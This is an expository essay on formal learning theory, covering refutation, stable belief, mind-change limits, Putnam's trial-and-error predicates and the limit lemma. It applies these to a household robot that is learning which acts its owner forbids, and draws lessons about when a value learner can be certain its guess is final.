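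A learner whose hypothesis class is all finite sets cannot detect that the correct set lies outside the class, even from full labels. Every finite record is consistent with some finite set, so the learner could always be wrong to declare that no finite set is correct. If Marta forbids every even-numbered act, the forbidden set is infinite and the robot's hypothesis class does not contain it, but no finite record can prove this.

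Classes that a learner can refute from text are very small, but those it can refute from labels can be large. Mukouchi and Arikawa proved that, for any fixed number *n*, the sets definable by a certain kind of logic program with at most *n* axioms form a class that a learner can both identify and refute from labels. By analogy, designers who assumed that 50 or fewer rules could describe a person's values might discover from labels that they had set the limit too low. The assumption could still be wrong if the learner had not refuted it, because the labels that expose the mistake might be yet to come.

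Learners need not stop at the first alarm. *Refutable Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions* (Jain, Kinber and colleagues, 2001) studies learners that see the values of a computable function in order, much as an informant might label acts in order. It compares three requirements for alarms. The strictest makes the first alarm final. A weaker one lets the learner withdraw alarms finitely often, as long as it ends on either a correct guess or a permanent alarm. The weakest requires only that the alarm sound infinitely often whenever the learner fails. Each relaxation makes more classes of functions learnable, and under all three, any hypothesis the learner settles on is correct.

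For the class of all finite sets, only the weakest alarm is possible, even with labels. Suppose an informant labels every act "allowed" until the learner guesses "nothing forbidden", as it eventually must. The informant then labels one act "forbidden" and the following acts "allowed" until the learner guesses that only that act is forbidden. The informant keeps adding forbidden acts in this way, so the target ends up infinite, and the learner never settles on a guess or an alarm.

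The weakest alarm is easy to build because it can sound whenever the guess changes. Jain and colleagues use this device to show that requiring the weakest alarm amounts to requiring reliability. In Marta's house, it would sound on days 2, 4 and 900, and nobody there could tell on day 900 that it would not sound again.

Jantke and Grieser (1996), in *Reflecting Inductive Inference Machines and Its Improvement by Therapy*, developed another approach, based on "reflecting" learners, which are meant to recognise when the information they receive exceeds their ability to learn. The central result is that a class has a learner that reflects and normally trusts its own competence if and only if the class can be reasonably extended so that reflection becomes unnecessary. Learners that must recognise the problem immediately are no weaker than those that may take an unknown amount of time.

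Jain and colleagues note that this approach allows richer classes than theirs, but for some of these classes, every suitable learner settles on wrong hypotheses for infinitely many functions outside the class. The finite sets of forbidden acts suggest how an alarm can miss such cases. An alarm that sounds only when the record fits no hypothesis will never sound for this class, because every finite record of labels fits some finite set.

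### Certainty and stable belief

Few everyday claims to knowledge meet the standard of ruling out every alternative. Gierasimczuk uses the logic of knowledge and belief to compare this standard with a weaker one. Each hypothesis is a possible world, and each observation rules out the worlds it contradicts. The learner knows whatever is true in all the remaining worlds, and believes whatever is true in the most plausible of them, under a ranking chosen in advance.

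Suppose the robot considers sets with fewer forbidden acts more plausible. Once Marta has named 3 and 7, the remaining worlds are the finite sets that contain both, and {3, 7} is the most plausible. So the robot believes that she forbids exactly these two acts, but knows only that she forbids at least these two. After she names 20, its belief is correct and no further true report can change it. But infinitely many worlds remain possible on that day and every day after.

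Gierasimczuk proves that the two kinds of learning correspond to these two states in general. A class is finitely identifiable if and only if, for every target and every stream, the deletions eventually leave the target as the only possible world. The learner then has irrevocable knowledge. A class is identifiable in the limit if and only if there is a plausibility ordering under which the learner's belief settles on the target for every target and every stream.

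Whether the learner converges also depends on how it revises its beliefs. Suppose a customer forbids 3 alone, 7 alone, or both. If the robot ranks the one-act sets as more plausible and deletes whatever the reports contradict, it identifies whichever of the three is true. Baccini and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that a more conservative rule, minimal revision, can fail. Minimal revision moves the most plausible sets that fit the latest report to the front, without deleting any or reordering the rest. After hearing "3" the robot believes "only 3", and after hearing "7" it believes "only 7". If the customer forbids both acts and keeps reporting them alternately, the robot's belief alternates too. No initial ordering lets minimal revision identify all three sets. For finitely identifiable classes, however, Baccini and colleagues prove that minimal revision always succeeds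 if it starts by treating all the hypotheses as equally plausible.

### Knowing without knowing that one knows

A stable true belief may already be knowledge. *Modes of Convergence to the Truth* (Lin, 2022) connects this idea with Plato's *Meno*, where true opinions are worth little until a person ties them down by working out a reason. Learning theorists interpret this tying down as convergence. In a 1998 passage that Gierasimczuk quotes, Martin and Osherson suggested that a learner might know the answer without knowing that it knows, since it may have no reason to believe that its guesses have begun to converge.

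This view has to exclude lucky guesses, such as that of a program that always answers {3, 7, 20}. Requiring a method that succeeds for every target in the class is not enough, because the nervous learner meets that requirement but would drop its belief in {3} after one silent day. Gierasimczuk describes this kind of knowledge as belief that is immune to all further true information, which requires a locking sequence as well as convergence.

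Suppose Marta's neighbour Nils forbids only {3, 7}, and the two make the same reports for the first 899 days. The robot believes {3, 7} in both houses, on the same evidence and by the same method. On the stable-belief view, it knows what Nils forbids but is mistaken about Marta. Philosophers who think knowledge can depend on facts beyond the knower's reach may accept this result. But it does not help someone who must decide on day 899 whether to let the robot sell the piano, because she can't tell whether the customer is like Marta or like Nils.

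The view may also grant more knowledge than its defenders intended. Suppose the robot adds "and this guess is final" to its guess each day. The addition is false through day 899 and true from day 900, after which the robot never withdraws it. It is then a stable true belief and, like the guess, comes from a method that ends with the truth on every stream. If that is enough for knowledge, the robot now knows that its guess is final, and therefore knows that it knows. Yet its record still fits Olga's list. A defender could accept this, but then even knowing that one knows would offer no practical assurance. A defender could instead require a reason for the addition that was missing on day 899, but then it is hard to see why the guess itself should not need one too.

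Irrevocable knowledge avoids this difficulty. In the logic Gierasimczuk uses for it, a learner that knows something also knows that it knows it. Kugel made a similar distinction in 1986, in another passage quoted in the thesis. He said that we know the results of computations but only think we know the results of trial and error, although thinking is sometimes more appropriate. This stricter sense of "know" is the useful one for deciding whether a system's picture of someone's values is final. The robot on day 900 has a stable true belief, and Marta would learn nothing more about what the robot might do if we called that belief knowledge.

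### Better and worse ways to converge

Learners that cannot reach certainty may still differ in how well they converge. Lin proposes ranking the kinds of convergence and requiring a learner to achieve the best kind that its problem allows. The ideal is uniform convergence, in which a fixed number of observations is enough in every possible world. When that is impossible, Lin considers in which worlds a learner converges and how it converges. Convergence everywhere, meaning in every world the problem allows, is identification in the limit. Lin has three standards for how a learner converges, and the table applies them to the class of all finite sets of forbidden acts.

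| Standard | What the learner must do | Result for this class |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly monotonic | Never guess wrongly, and keep every correct guess | Impossible |
| Stable | Keep every correct guess | Achieved by guessing the acts heard so far |
| No requirement | Converge in any manner | Achieved even by guessing {12} for the first million days |

The results follow from Lin's definitions. A learner that converges everywhere and is perfectly monotonic makes no guess until it can give a correct one, and then keeps it. This is finite identification. Stable convergence is possible here because the learner that guesses the acts heard so far has a locking sequence as soon as its guess is right.

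Requiring stability also helps with Salmon's objection about the short run. It helps even for the class of all finite sets, where counting changes of mind could not. Suppose a customer forbids only act 12 and stays silent for more than a million days. The learner that starts by guessing {12} is right for the first million days, switches to "nothing forbidden", and returns to {12} when she speaks. It is not stable, because it abandoned a correct guess.

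No stable learner for this class can include an act in its guess before hearing it. If it did, its guess might be exactly the set the customer forbids, but the customer might stay silent for a long time. The learner would eventually have to switch to the acts heard so far, in case those were the whole list, and so give up a correct guess. Lin proves a more general result of this kind, a version of Ockham's razor. To converge in a sufficiently strong sense, a learner must never accept a hypothesis more complicated than the data require.

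Like the limit on changes of mind, this standard does not account for harm and excludes the cautious robot that starts by assuming that selling the piano is forbidden. A manufacturer could still use a stable learner for the robot's beliefs and add a separate rule against irreversible acts.

Lin is mainly concerned with problems in which no learner can converge everywhere. The lunch program has such a problem if Ines may want duck and the canteen may never serve it. Lin's question of whether all ravens are black has the same structure if a white one may stay hidden forever. Lin proposes requiring convergence almost everywhere, which means that, for each hypothesis, a learner may fail only in a negligible set of the worlds where that hypothesis is true. A set is negligible if every finite record that fits the hypothesis can be extended to a longer one that still fits it but rules out every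 world in the set.

The worlds in which Ines wants a meat dish but never picks one form a negligible set of this kind. After any number of vegetable lunches she might pick meat, which would rule out all of these worlds. Lin proves for the ravens that the best achievable kind of convergence, among the nine combinations considered, is stable, holds almost everywhere, and covers a set of worlds that no other learner can enlarge. Only learners that generalise from the record achieve it. For Ines, this result favours a program that guesses "never wants meat" until she picks some. The argument justifies the method but gives no evidence about whether she wants duck, because "negligible" describes how the possible records branch, and Ines could still live in a negligible world.

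## What a limit on changes of mind tells the learner

A learner may know in advance that it will change its guess at most three times, without knowing when. It then knows more than a learner that knows only that its changes will eventually stop, but it may still be unable to tell whether its current guess is final. Putnam considered this case for trial-and-error machines and thought it "obviously better" to have a machine that never changes its mind more than *k* times, with the same *k* for every question.

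### Putnam's k-trial predicates

A predicate is a property that each number either has or lacks, such as being prime. Putnam calls *P* a *k*-trial predicate if there is a computable function *f* such that, for every number *x*,

*P(x) is true if and only if f(x, y) = 1 for all large enough y,*

and *f(x, y)* differs from *f(x, y + 1)* for at most *k* values of *y*. Here *f(x, y)* is the machine's answer at step *y*, with 1 for "yes". A machine that prints "no" until a given program halts makes at most one change, so halting is a 1-trial predicate.

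Putnam's Theorem 2 states that *P* is a *k*-trial predicate for some *k* if and only if it is a Boolean combination of recursively enumerable predicates. A predicate is recursively enumerable if some program confirms every true case, though it may run forever on false ones. A Boolean combination joins finitely many predicates with "and", "or" and "not". For example, to judge whether "program A halts and program B never does", the machine starts with "no", changes to "yes" if A halts while B is still running, and changes back to "no" if B later halts.

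The general proof extends this example. Putnam writes any Boolean combination as

*(A₁ − B₁) ∪ … ∪ (Aₙ − Bₙ),*

where the sets are recursively enumerable and *A − B* contains whatever is in *A* but not in *B*. The machine answers "yes" while it has found *x* in some *Aᵢ* but not in the matching *Bᵢ*. Each pair can start supporting "yes" once and stop once, so the machine makes at most 2*n* changes.

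Conversely, suppose a machine makes at most *k* changes. Anyone can confirm that it has made at least *i* changes, and that the *i*th was to "yes", by running it and watching. Its last answer is "yes" if it starts with "yes" and never changes, or if for some *i* it changes to "yes" at the *i*th change and makes no further one. That is a Boolean combination of things a program can confirm. (Machines with no fixed limit can decide more, as Putnam's Theorem 1 shows.)

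After the *k*th change, the answer is certainly final. If the machine made all *k* changes on every input, a program could wait for the last one and then give the answer, so *P* would be recursive. Therefore, if *P* is not recursive, the machine makes fewer than *k* changes on some inputs, and on those inputs we cannot tell by counting changes that it has finished.

Namachivayam (2026), in *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge*, proves a counterpart for learners that wait for evidence, with verifiable propositions in place of recursively enumerable predicates. For example, "Marta forbids exactly two acts" means that she forbids at least two but not at least three, and both "at least" claims are verifiable. A robot that starts with "no" needs at most two changes. It switches to "yes" when she names a second forbidden act and back to "no" if she names a third.

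### At most three forbidden acts

Suppose the robot's designers know that every customer forbids at most three acts. The robot guesses that the forbidden acts are exactly those it has heard about so far, and Marta makes the same reports as before.

| Day | Guess | Changes left | What the robot knows she forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing forbidden | 3 | at most three acts |
| 2 to 3 | {7} | 2 | act 7 and at most two others |
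| 4 to 899 | {3, 7} | 1 | acts 3 and 7 and at most one other |
| 900 onwards | {3, 7, 20} | 0 | exactly these three |

The robot knows that it is right only after its third change of mind. After the second, it can't be certain however long Marta stays silent, because Nils, who forbids only {3, 7}, could have produced the same record. In Nils's house, the robot is right from day 4 but never makes a third change, so it never knows that it is right. It becomes certain only about customers who forbid as many acts as the designers allowed for.

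No learner can guarantee success with fewer than three changes of mind. Marta can stay silent until the learner guesses "nothing forbidden", name one act until it guesses that only that act is forbidden, and then add a second and a third act in the same way. Full labelling does not lower this minimum, because an informant can label acts "allowed" on the days when Marta would have said nothing new.

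### Finding the limit by elimination

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a procedure for finding the smallest possible limit on changes of mind. It first removes every hypothesis that some finite record would single out from all the others in the class, then keeps repeating this step on the hypotheses that remain. Counting the first round as stage 0, the theorem states that some learner can identify the correct hypothesis with at most *n* changes if and only if the class is empty by the end of stage *n*.

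In the robot's class, the record 3, 7, 20 fits only {3, 7, 20}, so stage 0 removes this set and every other set of three acts. Among the remaining sets, the record 3, 7 fits only {3, 7}, so stage 1 removes the sets of two. Stage 2 removes the sets of one, and stage 3 removes "nothing forbidden". The smallest sufficient limit is therefore three changes of mind.

The stage at which a hypothesis is removed is also the number of times the learner may still change its mind after guessing it. An efficient learner guesses the hypothesis that would be removed last among those that fit the evidence, so each change of mind moves it to a hypothesis removed at an earlier stage. In the earlier result about learners with the fewest possible changes, the "simplest" hypothesis is precisely the one that would be removed last.

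If customers may forbid any finite number of acts, stage 0 removes nothing, because every finite record fits infinitely many finite sets of forbidden acts. The limit of three changes comes entirely from the assumption that nobody forbids more than three acts.

To change its guess as few times as possible, a learner may have to wait before making one. Luo and Schulte (2005), in *Mind Change Efficient Learning*, illustrate this with patterns such as 1*x*, where *x* stands for any non-empty string of 0s and 1s. After the string 10, the patterns 1*x*, *x*0 and *x* all fit. A well-known algorithm of Angluin's may guess 1*x*, then change to *x*0 when it sees 00 and to *x* when it sees 11. A learner that makes no guess until the second string needs only one change. However, a household robot that waits in this way may have to act before it has a guess.

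The limit can also be hard to calculate. Luo (2005), in *Compute Inclusion Depth of a Pattern*, asked whether any algorithm can compute the quantity that determines the limit for patterns with any number of variables. A computer search supported a simple formula, but only for patterns of up to seven symbols.

### Limits the learner sets later

For some classes no fixed number of changes is enough, but the learner can set a limit once it has some evidence. Suppose the robot's acts are numbered from safest to riskiest, and Marta forbids every act from some number upwards. Once she names act 5 as forbidden, her threshold must be 5 or lower, so a robot that always guesses the lowest number it has heard needs at most five more changes. Luo and Schulte give this class the limit ω, the first infinite ordinal. Ordinals extend the counting numbers beyond the finite ones, and every countdown through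 them ends after finitely many steps. A countdown from ω must begin by dropping to some finite number, as the robot's does when Marta names act 5. A limit of ω + ω would let the learner replace its first estimate once, possibly with a larger one. In *Ordinal mind change complexity of language identification* (1999), Ambainis, Jain and Sharma credit this approach to Freivalds and Smith and describe it as measuring how far a learner must keep revising its estimate of the changes to come. The class of all finite sets has no ordinal limit.

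### Abandoning a truth and abandoning an error

The Stanford entry, following Genin and Kelly, calls a change of mind regressive if the learner abandons a true hypothesis for a false one. The robot makes no such change with any customer, because it abandons a guess only when a report has refuted it. In Marta's house, it replaces one false guess with another on days 2 and 4, and replaces a false guess with the true one on day 900.

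A learner that is stable in Lin's sense makes no regressive changes, but it may still change its mind any number of times, as the robot does when customers may forbid any finite number of acts. In the emerald puzzle, a learner could predict after each of a thousand green emeralds that the next will be blue, before settling on "all emeralds are green". None of these changes would be regressive, because every prediction it abandoned was false.

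In value learning, a regressive change would be a switch from a correct guess about someone's values to a wrong one. If designers can prove that their learner never makes such a switch, each change shows that the old guess was wrong, but not that the new one is correct.

### What the limit assumes about values

Knowing that at most one correction remains could help Marta plan, but she still would not know when it will come. The limit also does not cap the harm, because correcting the guess {3, 7} counts as one change no matter how many times the robot has acted on that guess.

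Nobody knows the largest number of acts a person might forbid. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (2026) treats the choice of hypothesis class as a commitment separate from the guarantee. If Marta also forbids act 41, the robot wrongly becomes certain on day 900 that her list is complete. Allowing for fifty forbidden acts would be safer, but a customer who forbids three would leave 47 changes unused, and the robot would never become certain about her. A lower cap lets the robot become certain about more customers, but it is also more likely to be false.

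An assumed cap can also replace the original question with a narrower one. In an example from Namachivayam, Alice has promised Bob to keep enough money in an account as security, and Bob checks it regularly. He cannot decide, even in the limit, whether the account will eventually have enough and never fall short again. Changing his answer at most five times, he can decide whether it falls short at most twice and then always has enough. After a third shortfall he must answer "no" to this narrower question, even if the account never falls short again.

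Designers might instead derive a limit from the form they assume values take. Luo and Schulte show that a learner can identify any linear subspace of an *n*-dimensional space (such as a line or plane through the origin) with at most *n* changes of mind, by guessing the smallest subspace that contains the data. By a short derivation, this result applies to a driver whose values are a weighted sum of *n* features of a route, and who reports trade-offs that leave her indifferent.

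Suppose the two features are minutes and euros. The driver reports that she is indifferent to spending ten extra minutes to save two euros, so the learner infers that a minute is worth 20 cents to her. She then reports that she is also indifferent to a route that takes ten minutes longer and costs the same. Every combination of minutes and euros can be made by adding and scaling these two trade-offs, so the learner infers that she is indifferent to all of them. It makes its second and last change, and is certain that she cares about neither time nor money. In fact, she doesn't mind the longer route because it runs along the river, but the designers left scenery out of the features. No later report of indifference can correct the mistake, because every such report is consistent with her being indifferent to everything.

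### Counting mistakes

Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, draw a similar contrast between the number of errors and the date of the last one. At each step, their learner must produce a string from an unknown language that has not yet appeared in the evidence, and then it sees another string from the language. It does not have to name the language. Suppose two candidate languages have exactly a million strings in common. The learner can safely produce common strings while any remain, but the evidence may use them all up in the first million steps. The learner must then choose between the languages. It makes at most one mistake, which may come at step 1,000,001.

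For a finite number *N* of candidates, Kleinberg and colleagues give an algorithm that makes at most log₂ *N* mistakes, or nine for 1,000 candidates. Every candidate starts with weight 1. At each step, the algorithm produces the string for which the candidates that include it have the greatest total weight. It then drops the candidates that the next piece of evidence contradicts, and doubles the weight of the remaining candidates that did not include its string. With 1,000 candidates, the total weight never rises above 1,000. Each mistake doubles the weight of the true candidate, so a tenth mistake is impossible because it would bring that weight to 1,024. The algorithm also meets the best possible deadline for the last mistake, though that deadline can be very late, as the example with two languages shows.

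When the list of candidates is infinite, making few mistakes can conflict with meeting deadlines. One version of the algorithm makes at most 30 mistakes if the true language is the thousandth on the list. But Kleinberg and colleagues construct a list on which any algorithm that meets deadlines like those of earlier methods could make at least 999 mistakes.

They also extend the mistake limit to learning from demonstrations with an infinite list of possible reward functions. The learner sees an action that is acceptable under the true reward function, but nobody tells it whether its own action was acceptable. Marta's robot can count its changes of mind and stop at three, but this learner may not know which of its actions were mistakes, so it cannot simply count them.

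## Learning values that no program computes

So far, every hypothesis has been easy to apply once the robot has found it. If Marta forbids {3, 7, 20}, a short program can check whether she forbids act 12, and the robot lacks only evidence. But a person's values could be hard to compute, even given a complete description of them.

Suppose act *x* is starting program *x* on the household computer, and Marta forbids starting any program that would run forever. That sentence describes her rule completely, but no program can apply the rule to every *x*, because such a program would solve the halting problem. The example is artificial, and whether human values resemble it is a separate question.

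### Three kinds of missing truth

Suppose each of the robot's hypotheses is a program that, for every act, halts and outputs "forbidden" or "allowed". Marta's true rule may be missing from this class for several reasons, and the designers can fix only some of them.

The designers may have left out a computable rule, as in the earlier case where they allowed only for finite sets but she forbids every even-numbered act. A larger class would contain that rule.

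Her rule may instead be limit-computable but not computable, like the rule about endless jobs. No halting program is right about every act, so however much the designers enlarge the class, it contains no correct guess for the robot to converge on. The robot can still end up right about each job by using the revisable method for the halting problem, in which it runs a copy of the job and treats the job as forbidden until the copy finishes.

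Finally, her rule may not be limit-computable. Then any program that revises its answers will fail to settle on the right one for infinitely many acts. If it failed for only finitely many, the designers could add a table of correct answers for those acts, and the rule would be limit-computable. For some of these rules, a program can still settle on "no" exactly when "no" is right, but it cannot also settle on "yes" whenever "yes" is right.

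### No program learns every computable rule

To avoid leaving out a computable rule, designers might include every program that halts on every act. This class is countable, so some learner can identify it from an informant. But the learner described earlier works down a list of the hypotheses, and no program can produce this list. If one could, another program could take each act *n*, run the *n*th listed program on it, and give the opposite verdict. This new program would halt on every act, so it would belong on the list, yet it would differ from every program there.

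Gold proved that no single program can identify all total computable functions (those defined for every input) from their values alone. Schubert (1974), in *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem*, also credits Gold with showing that a program can identify any class of these functions that another program can list.

*Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) describes the argument for the negative result as forcing the learner to switch between hypotheses forever. Suppose a program *L* could learn every computable rule from the labels for acts 0, 1, 2 and so on. We can write a second program that contains *L*'s code and generates the labels. It repeatedly searches for further labels that would make *L* change its guess, and adds them to the record. The search always succeeds, because otherwise *L* would keep the same guess whether Marta forbade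 or allowed every later act, and it would be wrong in one of these cases. The labels follow a computable rule because a program generates them, but *L* never settles on that rule.

The troublesome rule depends on *L*'s own code, and nobody expects Marta's values to depend on that code. The theorem therefore rules out a universal learner, but it does not show that any particular learner will fail with any particular person. Designers who build a computable learner still have to accept that it will fail to learn some computable rules.

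Logicians measure how far a problem lies beyond ordinary programs by asking which oracle would solve it. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers every question of a fixed kind. With an oracle for the halting problem, a learner can guess the first program that correctly labels every act seen so far, because it can use the oracle to skip programs that would never produce an answer. Fortnow, Gasarch and colleagues, in *Extremes in the Degrees of Inferability*, point out that this learner keeps consulting the oracle even after finding a correct program, since it has to check the program against each new label. They also prove that no learner can succeed if it can ask the halting oracle only finitely many questions.

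However, a weaker oracle is enough. Adleman and Blum (1991) showed in *Inductive inference and unsolvability* that inferring an arbitrary total computable function in the limit is exactly as hard as deciding in the limit whether a given program halts on every input. Both problems are strictly easier than the halting problem, but no program can solve either.

We could also settle for approximate learning. Fortnow and colleagues give a short proof of a theorem by Harrington that a single program can learn every total computable function approximately. From some point on, each of its guesses is right about all but finitely many inputs, but the guesses and their mistakes may keep changing. A robot that learned Marta's rule in this sense could still be wrong about selling the piano, because each guess may be wrong about finitely many acts.

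### Watching how a person decides

Gold's result concerns a learner that sees only verdicts. Students usually see more, because a teacher works through the problem on a blackboard. Papazov and Flammarion prove that information about how long a computation takes, or about its steps, can make all computable rules learnable.

The robot can learn Marta's rule if its designers know in advance that the rule runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. The robot lists every pairing of a program with a polynomial time limit, and drops a pair if the program gives a wrong label or exceeds its limit. Because of the limit, each check takes finite time even if the program would never halt. A correct program with a high enough limit survives every check, and the robot eventually settles on a pair whose program labels every act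 correctly.

If the designers don't know such a limit, rough timings of each verdict are enough. The robot might record how many seconds Marta takes to answer each question. The timings need only be upper bounds, and they can be off by a constant factor that the robot doesn't know. To extend this result from Turing machines to any physical system that computes, Papazov and Flammarion assume that a Turing machine can simulate such a system with a limited slowdown.

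In the most informative setting, the learner watches a Turing machine read a symbol, write a symbol and move along its tape, but can't see the machine's internal state. Because the machine has finitely many internal states, the problem reduces to learning a finite-state machine that maps the symbols read so far to the next symbol written and the next move. Every candidate predicts the next step, so the learner can check it immediately.

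These learners are extremely slow, because the number of candidates grows faster than exponentially with the size of the program. An engineer also can't calculate, in general, how much evidence is enough. A "characteristic set" is a set of examples that guarantees a correct guess from the learner, whatever further examples it sees. Papazov and Flammarion prove that no learner for Turing machines has characteristic sets that a program can compute, even when the learner sees every step on the tape. So even an engineer who already had the true program would have no general method for working out which examples the learner needed.

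Applying the result to people requires further assumptions. The learner that watches each step has to know in advance what kind of machine it is watching. Marta's explanation of a decision is partial and may include reasons that played no part in it. The theorems also apply only if some program computes the rule behind her verdicts, because otherwise there is no complete computation to time or watch.

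### What trial and error can decide

Suppose now that Marta's rule is not computable. Putnam's Theorem 1 identifies exactly which yes-or-no questions a program can still answer in the limit.

The theorem uses two classes of predicates. A predicate *P* belongs to the class Σ₂ if there is a computable relation *R* such that, for every *x*,

*P(x) is true if and only if there is an a such that R(x, a, b) holds for every b.*

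We can think of *a* as a witness for *P(x)* and each *b* as a test that a genuine witness passes. *P* belongs to the class Π₂ if its negation has this form. Putnam's theorem states that *P* is a trial-and-error predicate if and only if it belongs to both classes.

One direction is almost immediate. If a machine decides *P* by trial and error, then *P(x)* is true exactly when there is a stage *a* such that the machine answers "yes" at every later stage *b*, and false exactly when there is a stage after which it always answers "no".

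For the other direction, suppose that the correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", always has a witness of this kind and the wrong answer never does. The machine tests the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on as possible witnesses for each answer. At each stage, it finds the smallest number that is still a candidate for at least one answer, and gives that answer. If the number is still a candidate for both, the machine may answer "yes". Every number below the smallest genuine witness eventually fails for both answers, and that witness eventually fails for the wrong answer. From then on, the machine's answer is correct and does not change.

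In the rule about endless jobs, a witness that a job finishes is the step at which it finishes. To check that a job never finishes, the machine tests whether it is still running at step 1, step 2 and so on. Putnam observes that the trial-and-error predicates are also exactly those that a program with an oracle for the halting problem could decide.

### Final answers that no program can confirm

Let *f(x)* be the correct answer to question *x*, and let *g(x, s)* be the answer that a program gives after *s* steps. If the program succeeds in the limit, then

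*f(x) = lim g(x, s) as s → ∞.*

A modulus of convergence is a function *m* such that *g(x, s) = f(x)* for every *s ≥ m(x)*, so *g*'s answer to question *x* is correct from step *m(x)* onward. As Dartmouth's *The Limit Lemma* (2022) explains, a program that could compute *m* could also compute *f*, by working out *m(x)*, running *g* for that many steps and reading off the answer. So if *f* is not computable, no modulus for *g* is computable either.

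So every fixed waiting rule fails. Suppose the designers have the robot run each job for a trillion steps per character of its code, and treat the answer at that point as final. A program can compute all of these answers, so infinitely many of them must be wrong. If only finitely many were wrong, the designers could correct them with a lookup table, and the patched program would compute *f*, which no program can do. Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, use the same patching argument to show that any program that tries to derive uncomputable predictions fails infinitely often.

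The robot could instead look for signs that a particular answer has settled. "The answer to question *x* has settled by stage *s*" is a refutable claim, because if it is false, the robot will eventually see the answer change. But if *f* is not computable, no program can verify this claim in every case where it is true. If one could, the robot could run it while watching for a change, and so decide whether the answer had settled by stage 0, by stage 1 and so on. The first stage that passed would give a computable modulus, so *f* would be computable after all.

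Some settled answers are easy to confirm, however. If a copy of a job has finished, "allowed" is final, and an engineer can prove that some jobs contain an endless loop. Suppose the manufacturer builds all such methods into a program that certifies an answer only if it is final. It follows from the results above that this program must leave infinitely many questions uncertified. If it left only finitely many, a second program could store the answers to those in a table and, for every other question, wait for the certificate and read off the answer. The second program would then compute *f*, which no program can do.

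The manufacturer can always improve the certifier, for example by adding a new method for proving that programs loop. But the improved version is still a program, so it leaves infinitely many questions uncertified. A certifier that certified an answer to every question would certify infinitely many wrong answers.

Unlike with the list of forbidden acts, the robot has all the evidence about the endless jobs, because it already has each job's full code and Marta's full rule.

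A person's values can be computable even if the system learning them has no computable modulus. Suppose Marta allows every job, but a robot runs each one and answers "forbidden" at the step when it finishes and "allowed" at every other step. The robot's answers for every job settle on "allowed", so the rule it learns is very simple. But a program that computed a modulus for this robot would give a time by which each job must finish if it ever does, and so would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The designers could confirm that "allowed" is the right answer without being able to compute when the robot will stop departing from it.

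### Right in the end, but never with a complete rule

For any fixed stage *s*, the answers *g(x, s)* to all questions *x* form a complete rule that a program can compute. If *f* is not computable, this rule is wrong about infinitely many questions, again by the patching argument. Yet each question eventually gets the right answer.

After a million steps, for example, the robot allows every job that finishes within a million steps and forbids the rest. It wrongly forbids a job that counts to two million and stops. After ten million steps it has corrected that mistake, but it still wrongly forbids a job that counts to twenty million and stops. The robot eventually corrects each mistake, but it never reaches a stage at which all its answers are right.

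A person who asks the robot only about job 12 may be satisfied with this, since its answer about that job will eventually become right and stay right. But someone who copies the robot's current rule into another system will copy infinitely many mistakes, no matter when she does it. Checking for stability would not help her much, because she could ask the same thousand questions every day for a year and always get the same answers while the rule remained wrong about infinitely many other jobs.

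In another sense, the robot does have a complete and correct description of Marta's rule, because its trial-and-error program never changes and determines every final answer. If designers allowed such programs as hypotheses, the class would contain a correct one. But the robot could find it and still not know how to act, because the program gives only provisional answers. The robot would be in much the same position as someone who knows that Marta forbids endless jobs and has to decide about one that is still running.

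### When the person's own answers are provisional

Marta may also change her mind as she thinks. Suppose her considered view about question *x* is the answer she would settle on after enough years of reflection. If the robot can hear her answer each year, it can adopt the latest one and will be right from some year on, so this involves only one limit.

A second limit arises if the robot has to predict her future answers, and can do so only by trial and error. Let *g(x, n, m)* be its prediction, after *m* steps of computing, of what she would say after *n* years. Her considered view is then

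*f(x) = limₙ limₘ g(x, n, m).*

The inner limit gives her answer after *n* years, and the outer limit gives the answer on which she finally settles.

For example, suppose Marta is considering house rules written as programs, and will accept a rule only if it gives a verdict in every possible situation. After *n* years she has considered situations 0 to *n*, and says "yes" if the rule gives a verdict in all of them. (Suppose, unrealistically, that she never misjudges them.) To predict her answer for a given year, the robot starts with "no", runs the rule on those situations, and changes to "yes" if every run finishes, so it changes each prediction at most once. Marta also changes her mind at most once, from "yes" to "no", if she reaches a situation for which the rule gives no verdict.

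Despite these few changes, no program can decide in the limit which rules she will finally accept, because that would mean deciding in the limit whether a program halts on every input. A robot that combines the two limits by spending *n* steps on predicting her answer after *n* years may say "no" forever to a rule that gives a verdict in every situation but takes longer and longer to do so. Computable schedules that allow more steps would fail for other rules.

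Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975), in *Limiting recursion and the arithmetic hierarchy*, determined exactly which sets can be decided with a given number of limits. With one limit, these are the sets in both Σ₂ and Π₂, as Putnam and Gold had shown. With two, they are the sets in both Σ₃ and Π₃, whose definitions allow one more alternation between "there is" and "for every". The pattern continues for any finite number of limits, and each additional limit makes more sets decidable.

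Schubert suggested picturing nested limits as the work of a growing community of learners. In the example, we could assign one robot to each year of Marta's reflection. If a house rule first fails in situation 40, robots 0 to 39 settle on "yes" and all the others settle on "no". In every case, all but finitely many robots settle on Marta's final answer. But Criscuolo and colleagues point out that with two limits there is no effective way to obtain, at any time, a guess that is ultimately correct. An early robot may have settled on an answer that Marta will later abandon, and a late one may not have settled yet.

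A single robot can still achieve one-sided success. It tests the situations in order, says "yes" each time it confirms that the rule gives a verdict in the next one, and says "no" at every other step. If the rule fails somewhere, the robot settles on "no". If the rule never fails, the robot says "yes" infinitely often. Kelly and Schulte call this refutation in the limit. The robot's answers give Marta little help on any particular day, because a long run of "no" could mean either that the rule has failed or that the next verdict is taking a long time.

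### Testing a rule without being able to apply it

Even if the robot can't compute a rule's verdicts, it might be able to test whether the rule is Marta's. Kelly and Schulte examine when a program can test a theory that predicts every observation, without assuming anything about which observations are possible.

If there are only two labels, we can use a program that can refute the theory with certainty to compute the theory's predictions. To find the theory's verdict on act 12, we run the program on every possible sequence of labels. Every sequence that gives act 12 the wrong label eventually fails. Because there are only two labels, all these sequences fail by some finite length, and the remaining ones agree about act 12. Kelly and Schulte prove that the predictions must be computable even if the program can only verify the theory in the limit, meaning that it settles on "true" exactly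 when the theory is true.

Therefore, no program that sees only Marta's labels can test in either of these ways whether she forbids exactly the endless jobs. If she labelled an endless job "allowed", her label would contradict the theory, but the robot could run the job forever without finding out.

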